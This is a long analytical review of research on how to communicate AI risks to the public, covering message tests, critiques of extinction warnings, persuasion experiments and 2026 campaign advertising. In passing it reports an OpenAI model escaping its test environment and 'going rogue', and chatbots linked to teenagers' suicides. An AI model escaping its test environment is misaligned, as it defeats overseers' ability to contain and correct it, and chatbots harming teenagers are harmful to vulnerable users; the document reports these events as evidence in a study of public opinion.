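- People aged 65 and over, particularly those with adult children, responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs.
- Women responded more strongly than men to the messages about children.
- People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health.
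- Weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.
- Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The last of these contradicts the paper's abstract, which calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Campaigners have repeated the stronger version. *Messages, frames and messengers*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposing a new organisation for communicating about AI, describes existential risk as the worst theme in every demographic group. The weaker version still counts against leading with extinction, but a student campaign, for example, should probably run its own test before dropping the subject.

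### Whether self-interest explains the result

Several of Trippenbach and colleagues' results suggest that something other than self-interest explains why jobs came first and extinction last. They lean towards the self-interest explanation when they write that extinction messages fail because they lack "immediate personal stakes".

People over 65 were among the most responsive to the jobs messages, although few of them have a job to lose. Many of those who chose a jobs message were presumably thinking of their children or grandchildren, or of the country, rather than of their own jobs. Concern for one's children or grandchildren is still close to self-interest.

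The same goes for children, since the theme ranked as high among non-parents as it did overall. In the focus groups, participants kept returning to Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long use of chatbots. Few if any participants are likely to have known either boy. These cases appeal to altruism as much as to self-interest, because each offers an identifiable victim who is easy to care about.

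The result for weapons of mass destruction is the most helpful for understanding why extinction failed as a theme. Both themes involve death on a huge scale and should remind people of their own deaths, so if severity or fear of death were the whole obstacle, both should have failed. People may find weapons more believable because weapons already exist, or easier to think about because someone has to use them. The news may also have helped, as the team mentions current worries about global security. The nuclear thriller *A House of Dynamite* can't explain the score, because it came out on Netflix a few days after the survey ended.

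Even people who fear for their own jobs may not turn to political action. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. They also talked a lot about respect and being replaceable, which a message about lost wages would not address.

A British trial gives another reason to distinguish worry about AI from willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, reports a randomised, preregistered trial by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. The 3,467 participants read about AI harms, and the researchers measured how willing they were to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100, but jobs scored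 only 58.

Environmental harm wasn't among the six themes in the American test, so the two rankings don't directly conflict. The British trial was also closer to real action, because more than a quarter of participants signed a petition. Willingness to act was associated with anger, a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for others. The trial may not show that concern for others causes action, since people who care more about others may sign more petitions anyway. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people act on AI mainly to protect themselves.

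I therefore think the Seismic test is fairly good evidence that extinction is a weak opening for most Americans when it competes with other themes, but poor evidence that the other themes are strong because they appeal to self-interest.

### One audience worried about itself and one worried about others

The paper also recommends two audiences, which differ in this respect. They come from an earlier survey that covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, according to the Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Respondents placed themselves between two opposed statements on each of 15 questions. Analysts combined correlated answers into indices, then used a statistical model to sort people with similar outlooks into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were unusually ready to take civic action and were also either unusually concerned about AI or in jobs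 exposed to it.

Trippenbach and colleagues focus on two of the five groups. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly and mostly have mid-level office jobs. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, are richer, slightly older and more progressive. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe, but they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations.

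The group that worries about others is one and a half times the size of the group that worries about itself. It is also the most likely to want more regulation, and 60% of its members say there is too little. This doesn't show that altruistic worry leads to more action, because the analysts chose both groups partly for their readiness to act. The October message test was a separate survey, so it can't show which messages work best on either group. But a campaign only about "your job" seems a poor fit for the World Guardians, who worry about others.

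### From chatbots to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that a campaign about chatbots and children can be useful even to someone who mainly fears extinction, because anger over present harms can produce rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. When many groups demand action on AI for different reasons, politicians have more to gain from acting, and the laws they pass may go further than the original complaint. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were also separate issues before they became parts of a single environmental agenda.

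Their main example is suicide linked to chatbots. Public anger about it could lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability for developers, and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators who learn to test chatbots for harm to teenagers would have some of the staff and legal powers they need to test more dangerous systems.

This seems plausible for children, but much less so for jobs. Jobs were the theme that scored highest, but they have the weakest connection to the rules that the paper hopes for. An AI system could pass every safety test and still replace an accountant, and a safer, more reliable system might replace her sooner. Workers who fear for their jobs have more reason to ask for retraining, income support or limits on layoffs, none of which would do much to prevent a catastrophe.

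The team admits the process could stall. Politicians might settle for age limits on chatbots, parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without giving regulators any lasting powers. AI companies might also organise against the campaign and dismiss it as a moral panic. To avoid this, campaigners would have to keep presenting each harm as a sign that AI in general needs better rules.

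Past campaigns partly support the claim that anger about a familiar harm can lead to rules against an unfamiliar one. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to harmful online content. Her case helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the content she saw and which ministers can extend. The post also cites a privacy campaign that began in California and led to laws in 20 states. In these cases, rules spread to other online harms and other states, but not to an unfamiliar kind of harm. The post calls this claim the least proven of those it makes.

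Other campaigns haven't spread much. Waging Nonviolence (2025) observes that activists have won bans on facial recognition in cities such as San Francisco, but that such campaigns remain local and separate. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion among Hollywood writers striking over AI, residents opposing a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

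### Leicht's case against a movement

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that trying to unite such groups would do harm. He argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that popular movements need simple demands that stay the same for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, would already have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to convince their members to change course, because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

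Leicht also expects other causes to take over the movement. Few people will join because of complicated arguments about loss of control, so organisers will have to recruit through jobs, inequality or dislike of technology companies. Those members may then want policies that have little to do with catastrophe, and politicians can satisfy them with "AI regulation" of almost any kind. The jobs theme has the same weakness, and Trippenbach and colleagues don't really have an answer to it beyond asking campaigners to be deliberate.

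His other worry is that an organised movement would make real public concern look fake. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, partly because they believed ordinary voters opposed it. If well-funded safety groups had been seen recruiting those voters, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. Experts who advise governments quietly could also suffer if the public linked them to the movement's most extreme members.

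The two sides partly agree. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Leicht with approval and agree that a movement narrowly about AI safety would be a mistake. Leicht favours small single-issue groups such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. They disagree about what to do once a parent has joined a campaign on chatbots. Trippenbach's team wants campaigners to connect her concern to the wider dangers of AI, while Leicht thinks single-issue groups work best when people don't mainly associate them with AI safety.

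Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is more hopeful about mass politics and suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals. Which of them is right depends partly on whether people who join over one harm come to care about other harms. Researchers could test this by inviting people who have signed a petition on chatbots and children to sign a second one on testing the most powerful AI systems. They could then compare them with similar people who never saw the first petition.

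## Extinction headlines and concern about present harms: the Zurich experiments

Trippenbach's team hopes that concern about AI spreads, so that parents who join a campaign over chatbots later come to care about catastrophe. Many critics of extinction warnings are less hopeful that concern about extinction will lead people to care about present harms. They think the public and politicians have limited attention for AI, and that extinction warnings use it up at the expense of people AI already harms. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction is a weak opening message. If the critics are right, it is also harmful, and does the most harm when it succeeds in getting attention.

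### The charge

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the real threats from AI include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft, and discrimination in housing and health care. They accuse AI companies of using "existential risk" to direct regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. In the summer of 2023, for example, company executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender consider toothless.

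*Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, also argues that governments that believe in an all-powerful machine will race to build it first, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It adds that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. *Nature and the Machines*, a reply by Price and Connelly (2023), describes such critics as wanting to push the question of extinction aside or into the distant future.

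The psychological version of the charge is that present harms seem trivial compared with human extinction. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) puts it as a question: "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?"

Critics made the charge again in September 2026, after one former and one current Anthropic employee warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, repeated the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that extinction claims may serve as a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Ball also complained that journalists drew attention away from OpenAI's poor security when they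 wrote that one of its models had "gone rogue".

An experiment can test whether reading about AI extinction risk makes people care less about bias or lost jobs, but a survey of readers cannot show how extinction warnings affect what investors, regulators and newspapers do.

### Three experiments in 2024

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about readers in three studies with a total of 10,800 people, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific. The first study, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Participants saw five headlines about either extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, except for the control group, who saw none.

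Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome in up to three ways:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the problem.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it did occur.

The extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third study also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the rise was 0.31 but the evidence for it was weaker.

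If extinction distracts people, the same headlines should have lowered their ratings of present harms. The table gives the effects on those ratings.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
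| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that remains significant after adjustment, whereas the critics predict decreases.

The adjustment matters because chance alone would make three or four of Hoes and Gilardi's 69 registered tests significant at the 5% level. The simplest method multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, so 0.03 among the second study's 27 tests becomes 0.81. Hoes and Gilardi used a milder correction, which turned the 0.03 for likelihood into 0.37. Without it, a supporter of extinction warnings could have cited the second study as evidence that they make people think present harms more likely, and a critic could have cited it as evidence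 that they make present harms seem less serious.

The fall of 0.42 is the best evidence for the critics. It appeared in the rating of impact, as expected if the prospect of annihilation makes other harms look trivial. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 only just misses the 5% threshold, which is a poor reason to dismiss it. A better reason is that the fall did not recur. In the larger third study, the same rating rose by 0.11, and the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42 but not a small one. The second study was the only one with British participants, and each person in it rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in the third rated every statement. Either difference might explain part of the gap.

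Extinction headlines made people more worried about present harms, perhaps because any frightening news about AI makes people think worse of the technology in general. But the control group read nothing, so some of the rise could come simply from having just read five headlines about AI.

A critic could reply that distraction is about priorities, since someone can become more worried about everything and still move extinction up her list. In the first study, the capability rating rose by 0.28 points for extinction and 0.18 for present harms, and in the third by 0.25 and 0.12. Extinction gained about a tenth of a point on present harms, a small difference that may be due to chance. Extinction also started well behind, and present harms remained the bigger worry. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion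 of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. This seems a roughly accurate summary of the evidence.

These results offer little help in choosing between self-interested and altruistic messages, because Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of harm and never had two groups read about the same harm with different people at risk.

The experiments also took place in the first half of 2024, before the events that now shape opinion, such as reports of an OpenAI model escaping its test environment and of Anthropic employees warning of extinction within a decade. Five headlines might have less effect now because people have already heard the argument, or more effect because it sounds less like fiction. Participants read the headlines in one sitting, whereas weeks of coverage could crowd other AI stories out of the news altogether.

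### Attention in institutions

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, treats the Zurich result as evidence that extinction headlines do not distract individuals from present harms. It leaves open what happens to political agendas, research funding and regulators' time, which are harder to divide between two problems than a reader's concern. *AI and the falling sky* argues that extinction talk diverts attention from fairness and from the transition to an AI-centred society. It also points to conflicts of interest when technology leaders dominate the public debate about ethics.

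Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this institutional argument step by step. In their version, extinction talk has four effects:

1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It allows technology executives to dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation.
3. It allows AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
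4. It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

If it has these effects, the argument goes, then it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

For each effect, one can ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. This is also a problem for Marcus's claim that warnings made the companies rich, since investors could have been responding to a popular product. More investment could also pay for work on present harms. Executives were prominent among those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so were academics and people from civil society.

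These replies show that the critics haven't proved their case, but not that they are wrong. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

Government actions in late 2023, after a spring and summer of extinction warnings, are mixed evidence on whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms. Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms.

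Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and sceptic of AI hype, once believed the distraction argument but has since publicly said he was wrong. He now thinks it is wrong about coalitions as well as individual opinion, because safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. His change of mind is some evidence against the argument, since he had no obvious reason to want this answer. A better test would be to track the agendas of particular committees or newspapers before and after a burst of extinction coverage, and compare them with similar ones that paid little attention to it.

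### How far one message moves people

The Zurich headlines shifted ratings by a fraction of a point. Before and after a single message, participants in several smaller tests answered a more direct question about how likely they thought AI was to cause human extinction.

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, with about 500 in the main round. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the chance again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points. Estimates across the survey averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

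With 500 people, those percentages mean about 100 went up and 75 went down. If each of those 175 had independently been equally likely to go up or down, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time. The survey is therefore consistent with the arguments having had no net effect on which way people moved.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because it suggested that experts put the risk at around 5%, and more than half of the respondents had started with a higher estimate. Someone who had said 20% would reasonably lower their estimate after reading it. Only about 45 people read each argument, too few for a reliable ranking, but this possible effect is worth testing because campaigners so often quote experts' estimates. A warning that an Anthropic researcher puts the risk above 10% might alarm or reassure listeners, depending on their own estimates.

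One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two genuine arguments. Respondents also rated it the third most compelling, perhaps because they thought it was a good argument about music. A high rating for "compelling" did not mean that an argument had made anyone more worried about extinction.

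AI Impacts also found that counterarguments affect people's estimates. In the first round, each argument was followed by counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. After the researchers removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimates than lowered them. Most message tests leave counterarguments out, although opponents will supply them in any real campaign.

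The audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 also heard replies, but the speaker was there to answer them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes and then took questions from a moderator, Greg Kestin, and the audience for another 48. Kestin and Soares describe the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the surveys taken before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

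The median rose much more, from 50% to 70%, but mostly because of the answer options. People chose among seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move from the middle of one band to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 chose a lower one.

Estimates rose most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, by an average of 12 points, and none of them lowered their estimates. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The different groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers did not simply have more room to rise. But they may also have been the most inclined to defer to a confident speaker, and the speaker was one of the two people running the survey.

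The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, ran earlier tests. *Paper Summary* describes how Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten groups of 50, each of which saw one article or video. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. When asked beforehand for the three most likely causes of human extinction, more than 90% did not mention AI. These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because few audiences today would be so new to the idea.

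### What a control group would have added

None of these tests can separate the effect of the message from the inflation that McDonald and Hanmer found when people answer the same question twice. Their before-and-after estimates were about 2.2 and 4.2 times as large as their randomised ones. If the same held for the Observatory's rise of 6.8 points, the real effect would be between 1.6 and 3.1 points. Nobody knows whether it does, since McDonald and Hanmer tested arguments about American politics, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the rise could be inflation.

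Random changes in people's answers cause a further problem. In the AI Impacts survey, estimates given with a slider shifted more in both directions than typed ones, probably because people couldn't find the same spot twice. Such changes roughly cancel out in an average, but not when a researcher counts only the people who went up, as Georgiadis did when she treated every higher estimate as a gain in awareness. By that measure, a message with no effect could appear to persuade a fifth of its audience.

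The Harvard team could easily have created a control group by randomly assigning half of the audience to answer only before the talk and the other half only after it. Nobody would then have answered twice, although people might still have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* measured the effect of its "Doomsday" packet only by how much the views of the packet's 97 readers changed, without comparing them with the four other groups, who read neutral texts. The "Doomsday" readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and lost confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising after such a text and probably reflects the small sample.

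The readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times as likely if there had been no change as if there had been one. The readers answered the same questions about work before and after, so repetition alone doesn't shift every answer, which makes the change in their view of AI's social impact more believable. The packet also allows a rough test of Ball's complaint about blame. Readers ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself by their responsibility for various harms. If doomsday stories drew blame away from companies, developers should have dropped in the ranking, but the data were about three times as likely if there had been no change as if there had been one. This is modest evidence from a short reading session, and none of the articles was chosen to test the phrase "gone rogue".

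## Campaign messages tested on American voters in 2026

A campaign script a few minutes long can cover both jobs and extinction, beginning with jobs and ending with extinction. Engagious tested scripts of this kind in its dial tests with conservatives and liberals. Blue Rose Research has tested far more messages on far more people, but its aim was to find out which ones win votes for Democrats.

### From lost jobs to catastrophe in one script

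The script that appealed to both conservatives and liberals had four steps:

1. Present harms: lost jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: a real incident in which an AI system behaved dangerously.
3. Future catastrophe: people using AI to cause mass harm or seize control, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Specific rules that the government should adopt because AI companies aren't taking safety seriously.

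Engagious had planned from the start to win people's trust by discussing familiar harms before moving to catastrophe. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, it based the case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to participants, whereas in July it had sounded like scaremongering.

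The incident probably made the risk seem more likely. It didn't make the risk more personal, because it had harmed nobody in the room. If disbelief is the main obstacle, a campaigner may gain more from presenting evidence than from adding the word "you" to a message.

However, dial tests without a control group can't confirm this. The main change between the rounds was that the firm both removed the company leaders and added the incident. If conservatives disliked hearing from Altman, cutting him would have improved their reaction whatever replaced him. A randomised experiment could separate the effects of these two changes with four scripts: one with the leaders' warnings, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither.

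Participants supported six rules whether or not they feared catastrophe: federal tests of AI systems, compulsory reports of worrying incidents, a "kill switch", stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres. Hardly any of these would save jobs, although jobs came first in the script. People may support a rule without seeing a close link between it and the harm that worries them. Fear of catastrophe could still affect how important they think the rules are, or whether they would keep supporting them after hearing opposing arguments.

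Conservatives accepted regulation only grudgingly, and they preferred specific rules to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

The first script included the self-interested argument that AI is making people dumber. The argument failed because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. They were much more willing to worry about its effects on children's education and development. People can easily exempt themselves from a general claim about harm, as many did in the surveys on job loss, so a warning about harm to listeners may work less well than the same warning about their children.

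Promises of personal benefit also did badly. When Engagious tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress, participants doubted its claims about longer lives, cheaper food and an "infinitely patient tutor" for every child. An AI company might have written a more persuasive script.

### Warnings from the people who build AI

AI company leaders know a lot about the technology but also profit from it. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), warnings that AI is immensely powerful support the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. Listeners who suspect this may take a warning about extinction as a sales pitch.

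Some people notice the conflict without prompting. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is more dangerous than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. His warning resonated with many respondents, but a majority didn't trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out that he was building the technology he warned about.

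The conservatives' reaction in the dial tests is still puzzling, because Republicans tend to trust AI companies more than Democrats do. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, compared with a gap of one point in 2024 (Axios, 2026). Gallup (2026) also found Republicans the most trusting group, though only 27% of all Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. People who trust a company to handle AI may see less reason to be afraid. Alternatively, the conservatives in these groups may have objected to the idea of catastrophe itself, and would have rejected it from anyone.

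Reassurance from leaders also did poorly. In a March poll of 2,716 people by Blue Rose Research, only 26% trusted leaders in government and the technology industry who say that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 67% distrusted them. Slingshot Strategies told respondents that an AI executive had predicted the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In response, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers, and many talked about their own work and households. A smaller share felt resigned, believing that the process had gone too far to stop. An executive who makes this prediction might be more believable than an economist, because the admission seems to go against his interests. The responses don't show whether he was, since everyone heard the prediction from the same kind of speaker.

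Toscano and Stone took the opposite approach and removed the speakers' names. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies, they asked American voters whether they agreed with five anonymous statements about AI:

| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must develop moral discernment | 60% |
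| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and installs a powerful elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

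The two most popular statements concern society's morals and the fate of workers as a class. None of the five statements tells listeners that they are personally in danger, so the test can't show how such a warning would have compared. It does suggest that voters agree with criticism of AI more than with praise, even when they don't know who is speaking. The institute campaigns against federal efforts to block state AI laws, but hiding the speakers' names gave supporters of the industry a fairer hearing than they might otherwise have had.

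The next step is to test the same warning with different names attached at random. The argument from expert opinion also did worst in the AI Impacts survey, so campaigners who plan to quote famous people should probably run this test first.

### Blue Rose's thousand videos

Blue Rose Research works for Democratic groups. It tests real messages and advertisements in survey experiments, according to *Republicans Unpopular 2025 Plan Leaves Them Vulnerable in 2026* (2025), a memo from the DCCC, the Democratic Party's campaign committee for the House of Representatives. The firm's main measure is how much a message increases support for Democrats.

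Between January 2025 and March 2026, the firm tested more than 1,000 videos styled like social media posts and influencer content. When it grouped the results by topic, videos with an economic populist message about AI, in which a rich elite uses AI to enrich itself at ordinary people's expense, raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

An experiment can show that a particular video changed votes, but comparing topics is harder because nobody randomly assigned topics to the people who made the videos. The AI videos may have had better writers, or more of those videos may have appeared late in the period, when voters' moods had changed. AI was also a newer subject, so viewers may have heard fewer of the arguments before.

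The number of videos on each topic matters too. Suppose the videos' true effects differ by 1.4 percentage points, the standard deviation for campaign adverts in 2018, and each test has a standard error of 2 points. The average for a topic with 10 videos would then have a standard error of

√[(1.4² + 2²) / 10] ≈ 0.8 points

and a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way. With 100 videos, the margin would be about half a point. A lead of one point would mean little in the first case and quite a lot in the second.

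Picking out individual winners is even riskier. If 1,000 videos had no effect and each test had the same 2-point standard error, the top-scoring video would appear to raise support by about 6.5 points by chance. Analysts can reduce this problem by adjusting extreme results towards the average or by retesting the winners on new people.

Blue Rose Research found a similar advantage for messages about personal costs when it tested 21 messages about petrol prices on 5,474 people (*New Research on Gas Prices*, 2026). The best ones described Americans cutting back on necessities as prices rose, and blamed Donald Trump for breaking a promise to lower costs. As with the AI videos, these messages combined a personal loss with somebody to blame, so either could explain the result.

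### A threat, an opponent and a guarantee

Blue Rose's example script about AI starts by telling viewers that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, including theirs. It then presents "mega-corporations" as the opponent, saying they want to fire everyone and keep the profits. Finally, it promises that anyone who loses a job to AI will get a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, free healthcare and a secure home. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for this.

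The threat and the promise both appeal to self-interest, while the opponent adds anger about unfairness. Viewers might respond mainly to the promise, which would attract many people who have never worried about AI. Anyone struggling with medical bills, for example, has a reason to like guaranteed healthcare. Promising a job first also fits public opinion. In a March poll by the same firm, 54% wanted the government to prioritise creating good jobs for displaced workers, and 17% preferred direct income support.

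To find out which part matters, the firm could make eight versions of the video, one for each combination of its three parts, using neutral material to keep them the same length. Each part would appear in half the versions. Detecting an effect of 2 percentage points on an evenly split vote would take roughly 20,000 people, or about 7,000 if the firm also asked about their vote before the video and the two answers correlated at 0.8. That is not much larger than its test on petrol prices, which took four days.

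The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticizes this message testing in *Polling as Propaganda*. It calls the 75% figure baseless and says mainstream economic research has produced no estimate close to it. ITIF argues that measuring how well such a claim wins votes amounts to "optimizing disinformation". It also accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions, such as one that makes people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs.

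ITIF is right to criticize the 75% figure. The script says that AI "is projected" to eliminate those jobs but gives no source for the projection, so a campaign shouldn't use the line. The criticism of the questions is also fair, and it is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages in the firm's polls. But it matters little for the video experiments, because comparing people who saw a video with similar people who did not can reveal the video's effect even if the video is misleading and the firm wants Democrats to win.

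A false claim makes the result less useful to an honest campaigner, because nobody knows how much of the effect depends on it. A version with a defensible number might do almost as well if viewers react mainly to hearing that their jobs are in danger, or much worse if they react mainly to the shock of the 75% figure. Opponents would also attack the false number in a real campaign. An experiment could compare the original with an accurate version, and then show half of each audience a rebuttal.

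### Votes for a party and support for AI rules

A video can raise the Democratic vote without changing anyone's opinion on AI. The Blue Rose script includes no call for safety tests, incident reports or limits on what companies may build. A viewer it persuades might want a job guarantee and higher corporate taxes while AI development continues at the same speed. Someone whose goal is AI regulation would consider that a failure, even though the video helped the party.

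Support for regulation also has less room to grow. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reports two polls from early 2026 in *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails*. In both toss-up House districts and states with competitive Senate races, 81% of voters preferred guardrails on AI. Only 8% in the districts and 6% in the states wanted no regulation. A message could hardly raise support much, but it could make voters care enough about AI to choose a candidate because of it.

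Messages that win votes for one party may even reduce support for AI rules, which many Republicans currently favour. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% of 750 Republican voters supported a plan for the federal government to test advanced AI systems before release. The question mentioned that President Trump was considering the plan, which probably raised support. If Republicans instead hear about AI rules mainly from Democrats who accuse Republicans of working "for the bots", some may turn against the rules. Blue Rose could check this cheaply by asking viewers of its videos about AI policy as well as their vote, and by reporting Republicans' answers separately.

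### What the 2026 advertisements were about

Two networks funded by people in the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic. Both worked partly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they operate independently of candidates.

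Many of their advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns, most of them from these two networks' committees. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Republican "MAGA warrior" in Texas. Public First's committees also changed their tone on Trump to suit the audience. Even groups with a strong interest in AI policy often seem to have judged that other subjects would win more votes.

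When Public First's side did talk about AI, it used several themes. Its first advertisements, described in Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026), supported one Republican senator's work on children's online safety and another's efforts to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. An advertisement in New Jersey appealed more to self-interest. It told residents that AI could harm them if Congress failed to protect them, according to *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC Group Begins an Ad Blitz* (The New York Times, 2026).

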